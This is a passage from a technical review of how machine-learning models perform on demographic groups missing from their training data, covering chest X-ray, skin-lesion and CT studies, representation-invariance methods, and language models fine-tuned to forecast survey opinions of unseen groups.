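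As the share of men in the training data fell, AUROC fell for men and rose for women. Men had a substantial lead when the data were all male, and women had a smaller one when the data were all female. The zero-shot gaps for the two sexes must together equal the sum of these leads. The direction agrees with the HAM10000 sweep, but Raumanns and colleagues published the scores for each sex only as plots and ran no significance tests because they had so few runs.

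With 5% men in the training data, or about 220 lesions, the standard network did about as well on men as on women, but with 5% women it still did much worse on women. Raumanns and colleagues suggest that the networks rely on features specific to men, such as body hair, but did not test this.

Raumanns and colleagues also tested the same networks on 1,179 smartphone photographs from Brazil and on 1,011 images from Italy that, like the training images, were taken with a dermatoscope (a magnifying device with its own light). AUROC dropped on both sets, and more on the smartphone photographs. The scores for men and women crossed less clearly on the Brazilian photographs, and stayed close together on the Italian images whatever the training mix. The strong effect of sex may therefore depend partly on how the ISIC archive was assembled.

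Every age band made up at least 5% of every training set, so the age experiments don't measure a zero-shot gap. AUROC was highest for patients aged 50 or under in all three age mixes and generally fell with age. Part of this disparity may come from how the bands were drawn. In the youngest band, the malignant lesions mostly belong to patients close to 50, while the benign ones come from patients across the band. A network could therefore rank many of these lesions correctly from how aged the skin looks, using little detail from the lesions themselves.

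### When training on the other group works better

Leaving a group out of training can even improve results for that group. In *Quantifying the Impact of Population Shift Across Age and Sex*, Čevora, Glocker and Bai (2024) trained networks to outline organs in abdominal CT scans. The training sets were equal in size, and each contained only male patients, only female patients, only patients under 50 or only patients over 70. They measured results mainly by the Dice score, which is 1 if the network's outline matches the expert's exactly and 0 if the two do not overlap.

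They subtract the score of the network trained on the same group from that of the network trained on the other one, so their figures have the opposite sign to the zero-shot gap. With the sign reversed, these are the gaps in TotalSegmentator, one of their two datasets, as a percentage of the average Dice score:

| Organ | Gap for women | Gap for men | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right kidney | −3.6% | 5.9% | 1.2% |
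| Left kidney | −2.5% | 6.2% | 1.9% |
| Liver | −1.6% | 0.7% | −0.5% |
| Pancreas | −4.2% | 2.8% | −0.7% |

The network trained on men was better for both sexes on every organ. Čevora and colleagues suggest that the men's scans were more varied. The standard deviation of kidney volume was 80 ml in the men's training scans and 69 ml in the women's.

The average in the last column largely removes this general advantage, because better male training data raise the gap for men and lower it for women. The average therefore roughly measures the benefit of training on the same sex as the patient, which is less than 2% for every organ. The age groups show this cancellation even more clearly. For the left kidney, the network trained on patients over 70 did about 1.7% better on both age groups, so the average gap is almost exactly zero.

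The largest individual gaps support Čevora and colleagues' conclusion that a change of population can matter about as much as a change of dataset, but the averages support it less. When they trained on one dataset and tested on the other, with age and sex matched, the average gap ranged from 0.3% for the right kidney to 5.2% for the pancreas. In their other dataset, AMOS, most gaps by sex were below 2% even before averaging.

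A study of acute myeloid leukaemia has a similar pattern, but with much less data. Sadafi, Hehr and colleagues (2023), in *A Study of Age and Sex Bias in Multiple Instance Learning*, trained a model to identify four genetic subtypes of the disease, as well as healthy people, from images of blood cells. They had only 189 people in total, so changing the share of women also changed the size and average age of the training set:

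| Share of women | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the training set | 89 | 119 | 122 | 81 | 61 |
| Average age | 46.8 | 49.1 | 52.3 | 54.9 | 56.7 |

For the PML::RARA subtype, a higher share of women in the training data improved results for both women and men. Training set size cannot explain this, since the all-female set was the smallest. A benefit from matching the patient's sex cannot explain it either, because that should have made the men's results worse. The women with this subtype may have been clearer examples of it. Only 24 people in the dataset had the subtype, so a few individuals could make a large difference.

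The results are also very uncertain because the test sets contained only 16 women and 23 men, or about three women for each of the five classes. Sadafi and colleagues mark differences with an asterisk for p-values up to 0.1, a looser threshold than the usual 0.05.

They also left each of five age bands out of training in turn and found that one subtype was hardest to identify in patients over 72. However, they compared results only between age bands, not with those of a model trained on the missing band. The cell samples from older patients were also of lower quality, so the model might have done badly on them even if it had been trained on that age group.

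### Training on some skin types and testing on others

The Fitzpatrick scale divides skin into six types by how it reacts to the sun, from the palest (1) to the darkest (6). Groh, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks Trained on Clinical Images in Dermatology*, labelled 16,577 photographs from two online atlases by skin type. They trained three networks to recognise 114 skin conditions: one on types 1 and 2, one on types 3 and 4, and one on types 5 and 6. Each network was most accurate on the unseen types closest to those in its training data.

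Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh (2024), in *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets*, found 1,425 pairs of nearly identical images in Fitzpatrick17k and confirmed that 98% of them were duplicates. In 803 of these pairs, the two images had different skin-type labels, usually only one type apart. If one copy was labelled type 2 and the other type 3, a network trained on types 1 and 2 could be tested on an image it had already seen in training. This could improve its results on neighbouring skin types even if it had not generalised to them.

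Abhishek and colleagues repeated the experiment on a cleaned dataset of 11,394 images. They also kept the test images separate from those used to choose the final version of each network, which Groh and colleagues had not done. The pattern survived:

| Skin type tested | Trained on types 1–2 | Trained on types 3–4 | Trained on types 5–6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 15.1% | 7.9% |
| 2 | – | 16.4% | 9.8% |
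| 3 | 17.2% | – | 13.2% |
| 4 | 13.2% | – | 20.2% |
| 5 | 12.2% | 25.7% | – |
| 6 | 9.3% | 18.1% | – |
| Training images | 5,340 | 3,312 | 935 |

These accuracies are low because there are 114 conditions to choose from, and random guessing would be right less than 1% of the time. The standard deviations across three runs were at most about half a percentage point.

The number of training images cannot explain the pattern. On type 4 skin, the network trained on 935 images of dark skin was 7 points more accurate than the one trained on 5,340 images of pale skin. On type 5 skin, the network trained on types 3 and 4 was more than twice as accurate as the one trained on types 1 and 2, although it had fewer training images.

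Nobody trained and tested a network on the same skin types, so none of these differences is a zero-shot gap. If a network trained on types 5 and 6 does at least as well on type 5 as one trained on the same number of images of types 3 and 4, the gap for a network trained only on pale skin would be at least 13 points. That would be much larger than any gap by sex or age in this section.

When a network trained on pale skin fails on dark skin, some of the failure may be due to disease rather than skin colour. In the original dataset, 25 of the 114 conditions have no images of type 6 skin, and the most common conditions differ between skin types. The network may therefore have had little training on the diseases in the photographs of dark skin.

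In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of skin tone from that of differences in diagnosis. They trained only a final layer on top of four frozen pre-trained networks. To isolate skin tone, they used a dataset with broadly similar diagnoses across skin types, where the task was to tell malignant from benign. Balanced accuracy differed by 0.10 to 0.18 between the best and worst of three skin-type groups, depending on the network. One network did worst on the palest skin and another on the darkest.

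Chance could explain most of this. Each group had only 55 to 77 test images, and the difference between the best and worst groups can never be negative. If a quarter of the images are malignant and the true accuracy is 0.65 in every group, the expected difference is still about 0.12.

Unfamiliar diseases had a larger effect. A network fine-tuned on skin cancers reached a balanced accuracy of 0.62 on familiar conditions. On a dataset mostly of rashes, infections and other non-cancerous conditions, it reached only 0.21 across seven categories, where guessing would give 0.14. Kunwor and colleagues had already trained a new last layer on those categories, so the network's representation must have lacked much of the necessary information. A network pre-trained on a broad range of skin images reached 0.36.

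This is good evidence that disease mix matters, but it does not overturn the results on skin type. The last layer was trained on every skin type, so the experiment measures disparity between types, not the effect of leaving one out. The tasks also differ, since Groh and colleagues' dataset consists mostly of inflammatory conditions, and skin type may matter more for those than for telling a malignant lump from a benign one.

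Other recent work suggests that variety in the training images matters more than including a particular group. *DermINO* (2025) reports that two newer models, PanDerm and MedImageInsight, performed relatively well on skin types 3 and 4 although their training data did not include Asian or darker-skinned populations. *CAMEO* (2026) reports that a lesion classifier trained mostly on pale skin became more robust when its developers replaced the skin around each lesion with skin of other tones. Random backgrounds worked about as well.

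### What label errors and confounding do to the gaps

Few of these experiments have a published figure for the zero-shot gap:

| Group left out | Task | Zero-shot gap | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men or women (Larrazabal and colleagues) | 14 chest diseases | Positive for both; plotted only | 20 overlapping splits |
| Men or women (Weng and colleagues) | Six chest diseases | Varies by disease; plotted only | 10 splits |
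| Men or women (Raumanns and colleagues) | Malignant skin lesions | Positive for both; plotted only | 5 seeds, no significance tests |
| Men (Čevora and colleagues) | Outlining kidneys, TotalSegmentator | 5.9% to 6.2% | Significant at the 5% level; no interval |
| Women (Čevora and colleagues) | Outlining kidneys, TotalSegmentator | −3.6% to −2.5% | No interval |
| Women (Sadafi and colleagues) | PML::RARA leukaemia | Positive; plotted only | 5 seeds, 16 women tested |
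| Men (Sadafi and colleagues) | PML::RARA leukaemia | Negative; plotted only | 5 seeds, 23 men tested |
| One age band (Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues) | COVID-19 | Small; training sets differ in size | 5 runs |
| Skin type 5 (Abhishek and colleagues) | 114 skin conditions | Not measured; 13.5 points between two other training groups | 3 runs, standard deviation 0.5 points |

Label errors affect many of these results. Software extracted the NIH and CheXpert labels from radiologists' reports, and such software can misread "no change from previous" as "no finding". When Weng and colleagues chose images labelled with a disease wherever possible, instead of at random, test scores rose considerably. They take this as evidence that many "no finding" labels are wrong, especially in NIH.

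Random errors in the test labels make a zero-shot gap look smaller. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a network that classifies 90% of women correctly will score 82%, and one that classifies 80% correctly will score 74%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 8. The errors cannot create a gap where none exists, because both networks are tested on the same women with the same labels.

A network that is equally accurate for two groups can appear less accurate for one if that group has more label errors. Suppose a network is right about 90% of both men and women, but 5% of men's labels and 15% of women's are wrong. It will appear to be right about 86% of men and 78% of women. A similar effect could partly explain why large disparities in pneumothorax detection appeared only on NIH test images.

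Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous because they can also create a zero-shot gap. Suppose radiologists' reports often leave out small effusions in women. A network trained on women will learn to ignore small effusions, so its answers will match the women's faulty labels. A network trained on men will detect these effusions and be marked wrong. It will look as if women need their own training data, even though the network trained on men is the better detector.

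Confounding can have the same effect even when the labels are perfect, as the pacemaker dataset illustrates. To rule it out, researchers would have to match the two training sets on features such as drains and pacemakers as well as on sex, and they can match only on features that someone has recorded.

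## Experiments that make the groups' representations more alike

Separation and sensitivity are correlated in X-rays, skin lesions and online comments, but this does not establish whether one causes the other. For X-ray views, for example, both may arise because fluid looks different from the side. To test whether similarity itself makes transfer work, researchers have to change how similarly a network represents two groups while keeping the data and task the same.

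### A penalty on the distance between groups

Alloula and colleagues tried this on their chest X-rays. When they trained the base model, they added a second term to the loss:

total loss = diagnostic loss + λ × distance between the groups

Total variation distance does not work well here because it depends on how many images fall into each bin of a histogram, and training needs a quantity that changes smoothly with the network's weights. They instead used the squared Mahalanobis distance between the groups' average representations. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far apart two averages are relative to the spread of the data in that direction. If the averages are 3 apart and the standard deviation is 1.5, the distance is 2 and its square is 4. They computed the squared distance for each small batch of images, separately for images with and without an effusion, and averaged the results.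 Typical values were around 100, so they set λ to 0.01 to give the two terms about equal weight.

They then fine-tuned the model on different allocations and tested it on five attributes whose groups had been far apart: X-ray view, type of scanner, whether the patient was lying or upright, support devices, and age. (They define the penalty only for the two views, and do not say whether they trained a separate model for each of the other attributes.) These are the averages:

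| | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance between groups | 0.995 | 0.87 |
| Change in a group's accuracy across allocations | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| Overall accuracy | 0.794 | 0.737 |

The standard deviation of the change in accuracy is 0.002 for both models, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Alloula and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that separation causes sensitivity.

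Their theorem about total variation distance cannot explain the result. Its upper bound on the change in a group's accuracy is at least 1.99 without the penalty and at least 1.74 with it. Accuracy cannot change by more than 1, so both bounds allow any outcome.

The starting distance of 0.995 means the groups hardly overlap. This is also puzzling, because most of the bounds in the main experiments were below 0.25, which requires distances of about 0.12 or less. Alloula and colleagues may have compared whole representations here instead of one component at a time, but they do not mention a change of method.

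### Lost accuracy as a rival explanation

The penalty made the model less accurate overall, but this does not seem to be enough to explain why sensitivity fell to zero. A less accurate model may be less sensitive simply because it has less accuracy above chance to lose. Accuracy above chance fell by about a fifth, from 29.4 points to 23.7. If sensitivity had fallen in the same proportion, it would have gone from 0.010 to 0.008.

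A more specific loss of information could explain the result. Suppose the network detects fluid from two cues. The first looks the same in both views, and the second works only in side views. Fine-tuning without side views can spoil the weight on the second cue, so accuracy on side views depends on their allocation. If the penalty removes the second cue from the representation, this dependence disappears, but only because accuracy on side views is low at every allocation.

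For a group missing from fine-tuning, the penalty seems to have done more harm than good. If accuracy on the group is close to overall accuracy, the ordinary model scores about 0.79 on it and the penalised one about 0.74. Leaving the group out lowers the ordinary model's accuracy by only about one point, much less than the penalty does.

Two further experiments would strengthen the causal claim. The first would lower a model's accuracy another way, such as by stopping training early, and check whether its sensitivity stays the same if the separation does. The second would vary λ, since Alloula and colleagues report results for only one value. If separation is the cause, sensitivity should fall gradually as the penalty increases, even at settings that hardly affect accuracy.

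A penalty on averages can also miss most of the difference between two groups. In the earlier example, two numbers are always equal among ill men and always opposite among ill women. Each number averages zero in both groups, so the penalty would be zero even though the groups do not overlap.

Parikh and colleagues had this problem with a related penalty on the Dutch census data, where the task is to predict whether someone has a high-level occupation. They penalised differences between men's and women's average scores among people with the same label. A strong penalty eliminated those differences, but the gap between the sexes' error rates rose from 0.055 to 0.081, and the score distributions still had different shapes. In the X-ray experiment, the total variation distance fell, so the penalty there had some effect beyond the averages.

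### What the two kinds of invariance cost

In their main experiment, Parikh and colleagues compared marginal invariance with class-conditional invariance, which aligns the groups only within each label. They used five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks, with groups defined by sex, race or the racial make-up of an area. The earlier figures for the Dutch data come from this experiment. They enforced each kind of invariance with fair normalizing flows, which transform a representation so that the groups' distributions match as closely as possible.

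They measured success with probes, separate classifiers trained to recover a person's group from the representation. A probe that can only guess has an AUROC of 0.5. The table gives the results for the data with artificially widened differences in base rates. The last three columns show the best probe's AUROC among people with the same label.

| Task | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, marginal | AUROC, class-conditional | Probe, ordinary | Probe, marginal | Probe, class-conditional |
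|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income (Adult) | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| High-level occupation (Dutch) | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Violent crime in an area | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Credit default (Taiwan) | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Fluid in the lungs (X-ray) | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
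| Enlarged heart (X-ray) | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.62 |

On the tabular tasks, marginal invariance lowered AUROC by 0.07 to 0.19, while class-conditional invariance lowered it by at most 0.03. An appendix listing individual runs has somewhat lower scores for class-conditional invariance, such as 0.84 on Adult and 0.86 to 0.87 on Dutch, and Parikh and colleagues do not explain the difference. Even by those scores, class-conditional invariance lowers AUROC less than marginal invariance does on every tabular task.

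The probe scores matter more for transfer. On three of the five tabular tasks, marginal invariance made people with the same label *easier* to tell apart by group. The earlier effusion example, with base rates of 16% and 28%, shows how this can happen. If the model gives a 1 to 22% of both age groups, then at best it gives a 1 to all ill younger patients but only 79% of ill older ones. Within each label, the distance between the age groups rises from zero to 0.21 among the ill and 0.07 among the healthy.

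Aligning two groups' overall distributions to improve transfer may increase the separation between them within each label, which Alloula and colleagues link to sensitivity.

The X-ray results suggest a better test of that connection. Class-conditional invariance lowered the best probe's score from 0.98 to about 0.6 and reduced AUROC by only 0.01. Fine-tuning such a representation on different allocations would show whether sensitivity to allocation falls when accuracy barely changes. Parikh and colleagues did not run this test because they were studying fairness. All of their training data included both groups, so their results are direct evidence about the drawbacks of invariance but only indirect evidence about groups that a model has not seen.

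### Why group information is hard to remove

Parikh and colleagues first tried the more common approach of adversarial training on the X-rays, in which the main network learns to stop a second network from identifying the patient's sex. They tested marginal and class-conditional versions, each at eight adversarial strengths with five random seeds per strength. New probes could still recover sex from the finished representations, with average scores of about 0.95. Even if the second network fails during training, another classifier may still find plenty of information about sex in the representation.

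They then tested eleven methods in 38 configurations on the task of detecting fluid in the lungs, training each configuration once. Only nine configurations reduced the probes to near-chance performance, and six of the methods never did. All nine also made the diagnosis worse, with AUROCs of at most 0.828, compared with 0.840 for the ordinary network.

Whether a method appears to work can depend on the probe. One method brought linear probes close to chance, but nonlinear probes still scored between 0.83 and 0.91. The information that only nonlinear probes can recover matters less if developers intend to train only a linear last layer, which cannot use nonlinear patterns either. With full fine-tuning, the network could turn that information back into a form that its last layer can use.

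Earlier studies reported that removing group information helps, but Parikh and colleagues suggest that the methods often left the information in place. They suggest the methods helped as other restrictions on a network do, by discouraging it from fitting accidental details of its training data.

### When removal can improve performance

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, prove that removing group information cannot improve accuracy when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. They divide the contents of an image into features caused by the disease and features caused by group membership. In a photograph of a mole, for example, these might be the mole itself and the colour of the surrounding skin. There are then two cases:

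- If skin colour adds nothing to the prediction once the model has examined the mole, ordinary training has no reason to keep it, and there is nothing to remove.
- If skin colour does help to predict the label in the training data, it helps just as much in the test data, and removing it lowers accuracy.

The proof assumes that an ordinary network keeps exactly the features that help it predict the label, but real networks keep more. In the data that Parikh and colleagues used for fluid in the lungs, 20.5% of women and 30.9% of men had a positive label. A probe could identify sex with an AUROC of about 0.55 from a representation that contained only a perfect diagnosis, but it reached 0.98 from the ordinary network's representation. Evidently, some of this extra information can be removed without much loss.

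The proof does not cover unseen groups, because the distribution changes when such a group appears. Group features that helped in training may then cause errors. Jones and colleagues tested this in 660 training runs with X-rays, skin images and photographs of the retina. They distorted the training data for one of two groups and tested the models on undistorted data. Depending on the run, they deleted examples so that the base rates differed, gave the group wrong labels, or corrupted its images so that the disease looked different.

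Removing group information helped only when the disease looked different in the two groups and a classifier could easily identify the group from the image. The model then performed better on the disadvantaged group than with ordinary training, and about as well on the other group. When the base rates or labels were altered, removal helped little. When the groups were hard to identify, removal made accuracy substantially worse for both.

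Removing group information tended to help more when that information was easier to identify. The correlation was fairly strong, with a Kendall coefficient of about 0.6 for each group. Jones and colleagues suggest that information that is easy to identify is also easier to isolate, whereas a faint signal may be entangled with signs of the disease.

However, the eleven combinations of dataset and attribute form two clusters. The five with the least identifiable groups all come from the skin and retina datasets, and the other six all come from two much larger chest X-ray datasets. Dataset size or image type could therefore produce the same correlation. As in Parikh and colleagues' study, both groups were present in the training data.

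### Retraining only the classifier

Developers can also leave the representation alone and correct the last layer. Yang and colleagues compared the two approaches in their 2023 benchmark, for which they trained over 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets. They balanced the data by drawing equally from every group, or from every class if they had no group labels, and did this separately for the representation and the classifier. The figures are average changes, in percentage points, in accuracy on the worst-served group compared with ordinary training:

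| Type of shift | Balanced data for the representation | Balanced data for the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Unseen attributes | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The large gains suggest that ordinary training often produces a representation with the necessary features but a last layer that weights them wrongly. For example, a model that uses a water background to identify waterbirds may also represent the birds' shape well. Training a last layer on a few hundred balanced examples can be enough to make the model use the shape.

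Balancing did not help with unseen attributes. The average loss of 0.4 points is too small to mean much, but there was no gain because developers cannot give more weight to examples that they do not have. Individual results varied, and one method that retrained the classifier raised accuracy on the worst-served group from 27.7% to 33.1% on Living17, a dataset of animal photographs in which the test animals belong to different subtypes from those in training.

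More pre-training data had a clearer effect. Accuracy on the worst-served group rose consistently when Yang and colleagues replaced a network pre-trained on the standard ImageNet collection with one pre-trained on a larger version. It rose again with a network pre-trained on a much larger set of social media photographs. This agrees with the earlier result that pre-training determines whatever the fine-tuning data do not. A larger collection is also more likely to contain examples of the attribute missing from the fine-tuning data, so the improvement may come partly from exposure to that attribute rather than from better generalisation.

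The unseen attributes in this benchmark were animal subtypes and photograph backgrounds. A photograph's background can change without changing the object, whereas age can change how a disease looks. The benchmark is therefore better evidence for the general point about balancing than for any estimate of how well models transfer to new groups of people.

### Information that the classifier does not use

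If retraining the last layer can correct a bias, group information in the representation need not be harmful. If the last layer gives a feature zero weight, that feature has no effect on the prediction, so the model can treat two groups the same even when its representation separates them completely.

A detector of AI-generated faces gives a recent example. Ezeakunne, Olabamipe and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Invariant Learning for Fair Deepfake Detection*, trained it on about 1.3 million images of people in six groups, defined by gender and three ranges of skin tone. The largest group had over a hundred times as many images as the smallest. They sampled the groups equally and alternated between two steps:

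1. They looked for the way of sorting the six groups into sets that made the detector's losses differ most between sets.
2. They trained the detector so that the same final classifier would be the best choice for every set, with further penalties for differences between the groups in how often it called images, and genuine photographs in particular, fake.

The finished detector misclassified 2.4% of genuine photographs as fake, compared with 11.0% for PG-FDD, an earlier detector also designed for fairness. The largest difference between any two of the six groups, in either this error rate or the share of fakes detected, was 1.5 percentage points, compared with 9.6 for PG-FDD.

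Ezeakunne and colleagues then trained a linear probe to identify the group from each detector's representation. Always choosing the most common group would be right 17.0% of the time. The probe was right only 22.1% of the time for PG-FDD. It was right 41.1% and 37.7% of the time for the new detector and another earlier one, DAG-FDD, but the paper doesn't make clear which figure belongs to which detector. Either way, the new detector had much smaller disparities than PG-FDD even though its representation contained more information about the group that a linear probe could use.

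The comparison does not isolate the effect of that information, because the detectors differ in other ways and the new one makes far fewer errors overall. Smaller experiments that use a single detector design are more informative about the training method. With 50,000 training images, the largest difference between groups was 17.2 points with ordinary training, 14.3 with balanced sampling and 6.5 with the full method. Training with the penalties but without the step that looks for a shared classifier produced a useless detector that labelled every image fake, which made error rates identical across groups.

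In *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) instead changed chest X-ray representations taken from frozen pre-trained networks. They applied LEACE, a formula that removes whatever a linear classifier could use to identify a patient's sex, race or age group, and then trained new classifiers on the result. Underdiagnosis rates (how often a classifier reports "no finding" for a patient who has one) became more similar across age groups.

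This does not necessarily mean that ill patients of different ages now had similar representations. A linear classifier can identify a group only if the groups' average representations differ, so LEACE in effect gives every group the same average. A linear last layer must then give every age group the same average score. If younger patients are more often healthy, an ordinary classifier will tend to give them higher scores for "no finding", even when they are ill. Equalising the averages would lower those scores, which would reduce underdiagnosis in younger patients but cause more false alarms among the healthy ones. The benefit Askari and Golnari found may have come from ignoring base rates in this way.

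The same method also left much of the information about sex in the X-ray network that Parikh and colleagues studied, where the best probe still identified sex with an AUROC of 0.96. A change in disparities is therefore poor evidence that a representation no longer contains group information, and finding that information is poor evidence that a classifier uses it.

### Why encoding matters more for an unseen group

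The face detector could learn to ignore group information because its training data included all six groups. If a cue led to more mistakes in one group than in another, training could reduce the weight on it. Fine-tuning cannot make this correction for a group that is missing from its data.

In the earlier linear example, the coordinate *g* marked the group. Fine-tuning on the seen group put half of the necessary offset on *g*, so the model classified everyone in the unseen group as ill. With examples from both groups, the weight on *g* would have been zero, and the coordinate would not have affected the predictions.

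Removing *g* from the representation would also have solved the problem, because the constant would then have to provide the whole offset and the classifier would work for both groups. Group information that is harmless when every group is in the fine-tuning data can therefore cause errors when one is missing. This is a better reason to want similar representations than fairness between the groups already in that data.

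However, developers need examples from both groups to find *g* and remove it. Alloula and colleagues applied their penalty while training the base model, when both groups were still in the data. Kehrenberg and colleagues' method for finding missing combinations of digit and colour needed unlabelled images of those combinations. If a group is also absent from pre-training, developers can only align the groups they have and hope that the same change helps with the new one.

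## Language models asked to predict the views of a group they were not tuned on

Some researchers fine-tune language models to predict how a group will answer a survey question, which pollsters would like to know before paying to ask it. The researchers name the group in the prompt, add a multiple-choice question, and use the model's probability for each answer to predict the share of the group that will choose it. An unseen subgroup is one that the fine-tuning prompts never named.

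A forecast of opinions has to change with the group. If 70% of Republicans and 25% of Democrats agree with a statement, a model that gives the same forecast for both must be off by at least 22.5 points for one of them. In diagnosis, by contrast, class-conditional invariance helps a model transfer because fluid around the lungs is the same finding whoever the patient is. Each comment in the toxic-comment data also has one correct label, even though the comments mention groups.

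Transfer to an unseen group therefore has to rely on the group's description. Suppose a model has learned in pre-training to place five political labels on a scale from −2 (very liberal) to 2 (very conservative). Fine-tuning on liberals, moderates and conservatives teaches it that agreement with some kind of statement is 50% among moderates and rises by 15 points with each step up the scale. The model can then forecast 80% agreement among the very conservative without any fine-tuning data from them. This extrapolation works only if pre-training put the label in the right place and the trend continues beyond the groups in the data. It cannot work for a label such as "other", which has no clear place on any scale.

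### How much closer the forecasts get

The main evidence comes from *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025). They used low-rank adapters to fine-tune four models from 2023 and 2024 (Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-70B) on 3,229 questions from a Pew Research Center survey panel in the US. The prompts named 22 groups, each defined by one trait, such as region, education, race, income, party or religion. The models were trained to bring their probabilities for the answer letters closer to the share of the group that chose each answer.

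They then tested the models on about 500 other questions from the same panel. They compared each forecast with the real answers using the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability is in the wrong place and how far it would have to move along the answer scale. If most people chose "somewhat likely", a forecast of "very likely" gives a smaller distance than one of "very unlikely".

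A baseline that gives every answer the same probability scores 0.178 on average. Resampling the survey's own respondents gives 0.031, roughly the error from sampling alone. Llama-2-7B scored 0.173 before fine-tuning, hardly better than the baseline, and 0.106 afterwards. The other three models scored between 0.094 and 0.102 after fine-tuning.

For Llama-2-7B, Suh and colleagues also tested 23 groups that the fine-tuning data had never named. They report how much of the distance between the original score and the sampling floor each group's forecast covered. For people aged 18 to 29, the score fell from 0.185 to 0.096 and the floor was 0.023, so fine-tuning closed 0.089 of a gap of 0.162, or 55%. The average was 43% for the unseen groups and 47% for the 22 seen ones. These are some of the groups:

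| Group | In fine-tuning? | Sampling floor | Before | After | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | No | 0.026 | 0.208 | 0.107 | 56% |
| Conservative | Yes | 0.021 | 0.169 | 0.103 | 45% |
| Aged 18–29 | No | 0.023 | 0.185 | 0.096 | 55% |
| Aged 65 and over | No | 0.013 | 0.195 | 0.115 | 44% |
| Muslim | Yes | 0.089 | 0.202 | 0.159 | 38% |
| Hindu | Yes | 0.079 | 0.211 | 0.160 | 39% |
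| Orthodox Christian | No | 0.083 | 0.221 | 0.180 | 30% |
| Race "other" | No | 0.050 | 0.180 | 0.144 | 28% |

The forecasts for Hindus and Muslims improved less than those for the average unseen group, even though both groups were in the training data. Each makes up less than 1% of the panel, and their high floors indicate that their survey figures are noisy. The weak result for Orthodox Christians may therefore be due as much to small samples as to the group's absence from training. Suh and colleagues suspect that the race label "other" covers too many backgrounds for a model to infer its members' views from those of the four racial groups in training.

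The difference between 47% and 43% is not a zero-shot gap, because the two averages cover different groups.

### Learning the questions without learning the group

A model can get closer to every group's answers without learning anything about the groups. The chat version of Llama-2-7B scored poorly before fine-tuning (0.308) because it put most of its probability on a single answer letter. Fine-tuning lowered the score to 0.109, but giving every answer the same probability would have achieved about two thirds of that improvement.

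In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a control that separates the two kinds of learning. They fine-tuned seven models on country-level answers from the World Values Survey, leaving out all eight African countries in their data. They asked the models to predict the answers from those countries, once with the right country in the prompt and once with a country picked at random. The table gives the results for questions that appeared in the training data for other countries. A score of 1 means the prediction matches the real answers exactly.

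| Model | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned, random country named | Fine-tuned, right country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 0.754 | 0.829 | 0.859 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.756 | 0.820 | 0.869 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.768 | 0.823 | 0.858 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 0.645 | 0.764 | 0.781 |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 0.716 | 0.784 | 0.816 |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 0.683 | 0.789 | 0.821 |

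Most of the improvement remains when the prompt names the wrong country. The share that depends on naming the correct country ranges from about an eighth (Qwen 7B) to a little over two fifths (Vicuna-13B). The rest probably comes from learning how people in most countries answer each question.

The smaller part is still real transfer. Before fine-tuning, naming the right African country instead of a random one raised the score by at most 0.024. Afterwards it raised the score by 0.017 to 0.055, and the benefit grew in all seven models. Fine-tuning on other countries taught the models to make more use of a country's name, including names absent from the fine-tuning data.

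Another of Cao and colleagues' checks suggests that some of the learning was superficial. When they shuffled the order of the answer options, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on the African countries fell from 0.881 to 0.820, a slightly larger drop than when they named a random country. The model had apparently learned, in part, which answer letters tend to be popular for each question. On new questions, where it could not have learned this, shuffling lowered the score by only 0.022, less than the 0.032 drop from naming a random country.

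Suh and colleagues used a finer version of the wrong-name test. They prompted the model with one group and compared its forecast with the real answers of another, for every pair of groups within a trait. People's answers differ more when their groups are further apart, so postgraduates disagree more with people who did not finish high school than with other graduates. The fine-tuned Llama-2-7B reproduced this pattern across six levels of education, although its training data included only two of them. The model did not show the pattern without fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model also followed the human pattern for age, party and ideology, but its forecasts for people whose race was listed as "other" were poor. This is good evidence that the model uses the labels, though the comparison relies on heat maps and does not measure how closely the patterns match.

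### How new is a group that was left out?

Many of the unseen groups resemble groups in the training data. For example, the data included "conservative" but not "very conservative". A developer could ask the model about conservatives and use the answer for very conservative people too. The model has learned something about the missing group only if it predicts that group's views better when the prompt names that group than when it names the similar one.

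Age is a stronger test because the fine-tuning data named no age band. The forecasts for the four age bands still closed 45% of the gap on average. But young people's opinions had already influenced what the model learned. Each respondent under 30 also has a sex, a region and often a party, so their answers counted towards the training figures for groups such as women, Southerners or Democrats.

Leaving out whole countries avoids this problem, since nobody in the Nigerian sample also counts as a respondent from Peru. But similar countries can remain in the fine-tuning data. Cao and colleagues, for example, removed Egypt and Tunisia but not the Arab countries outside Africa.

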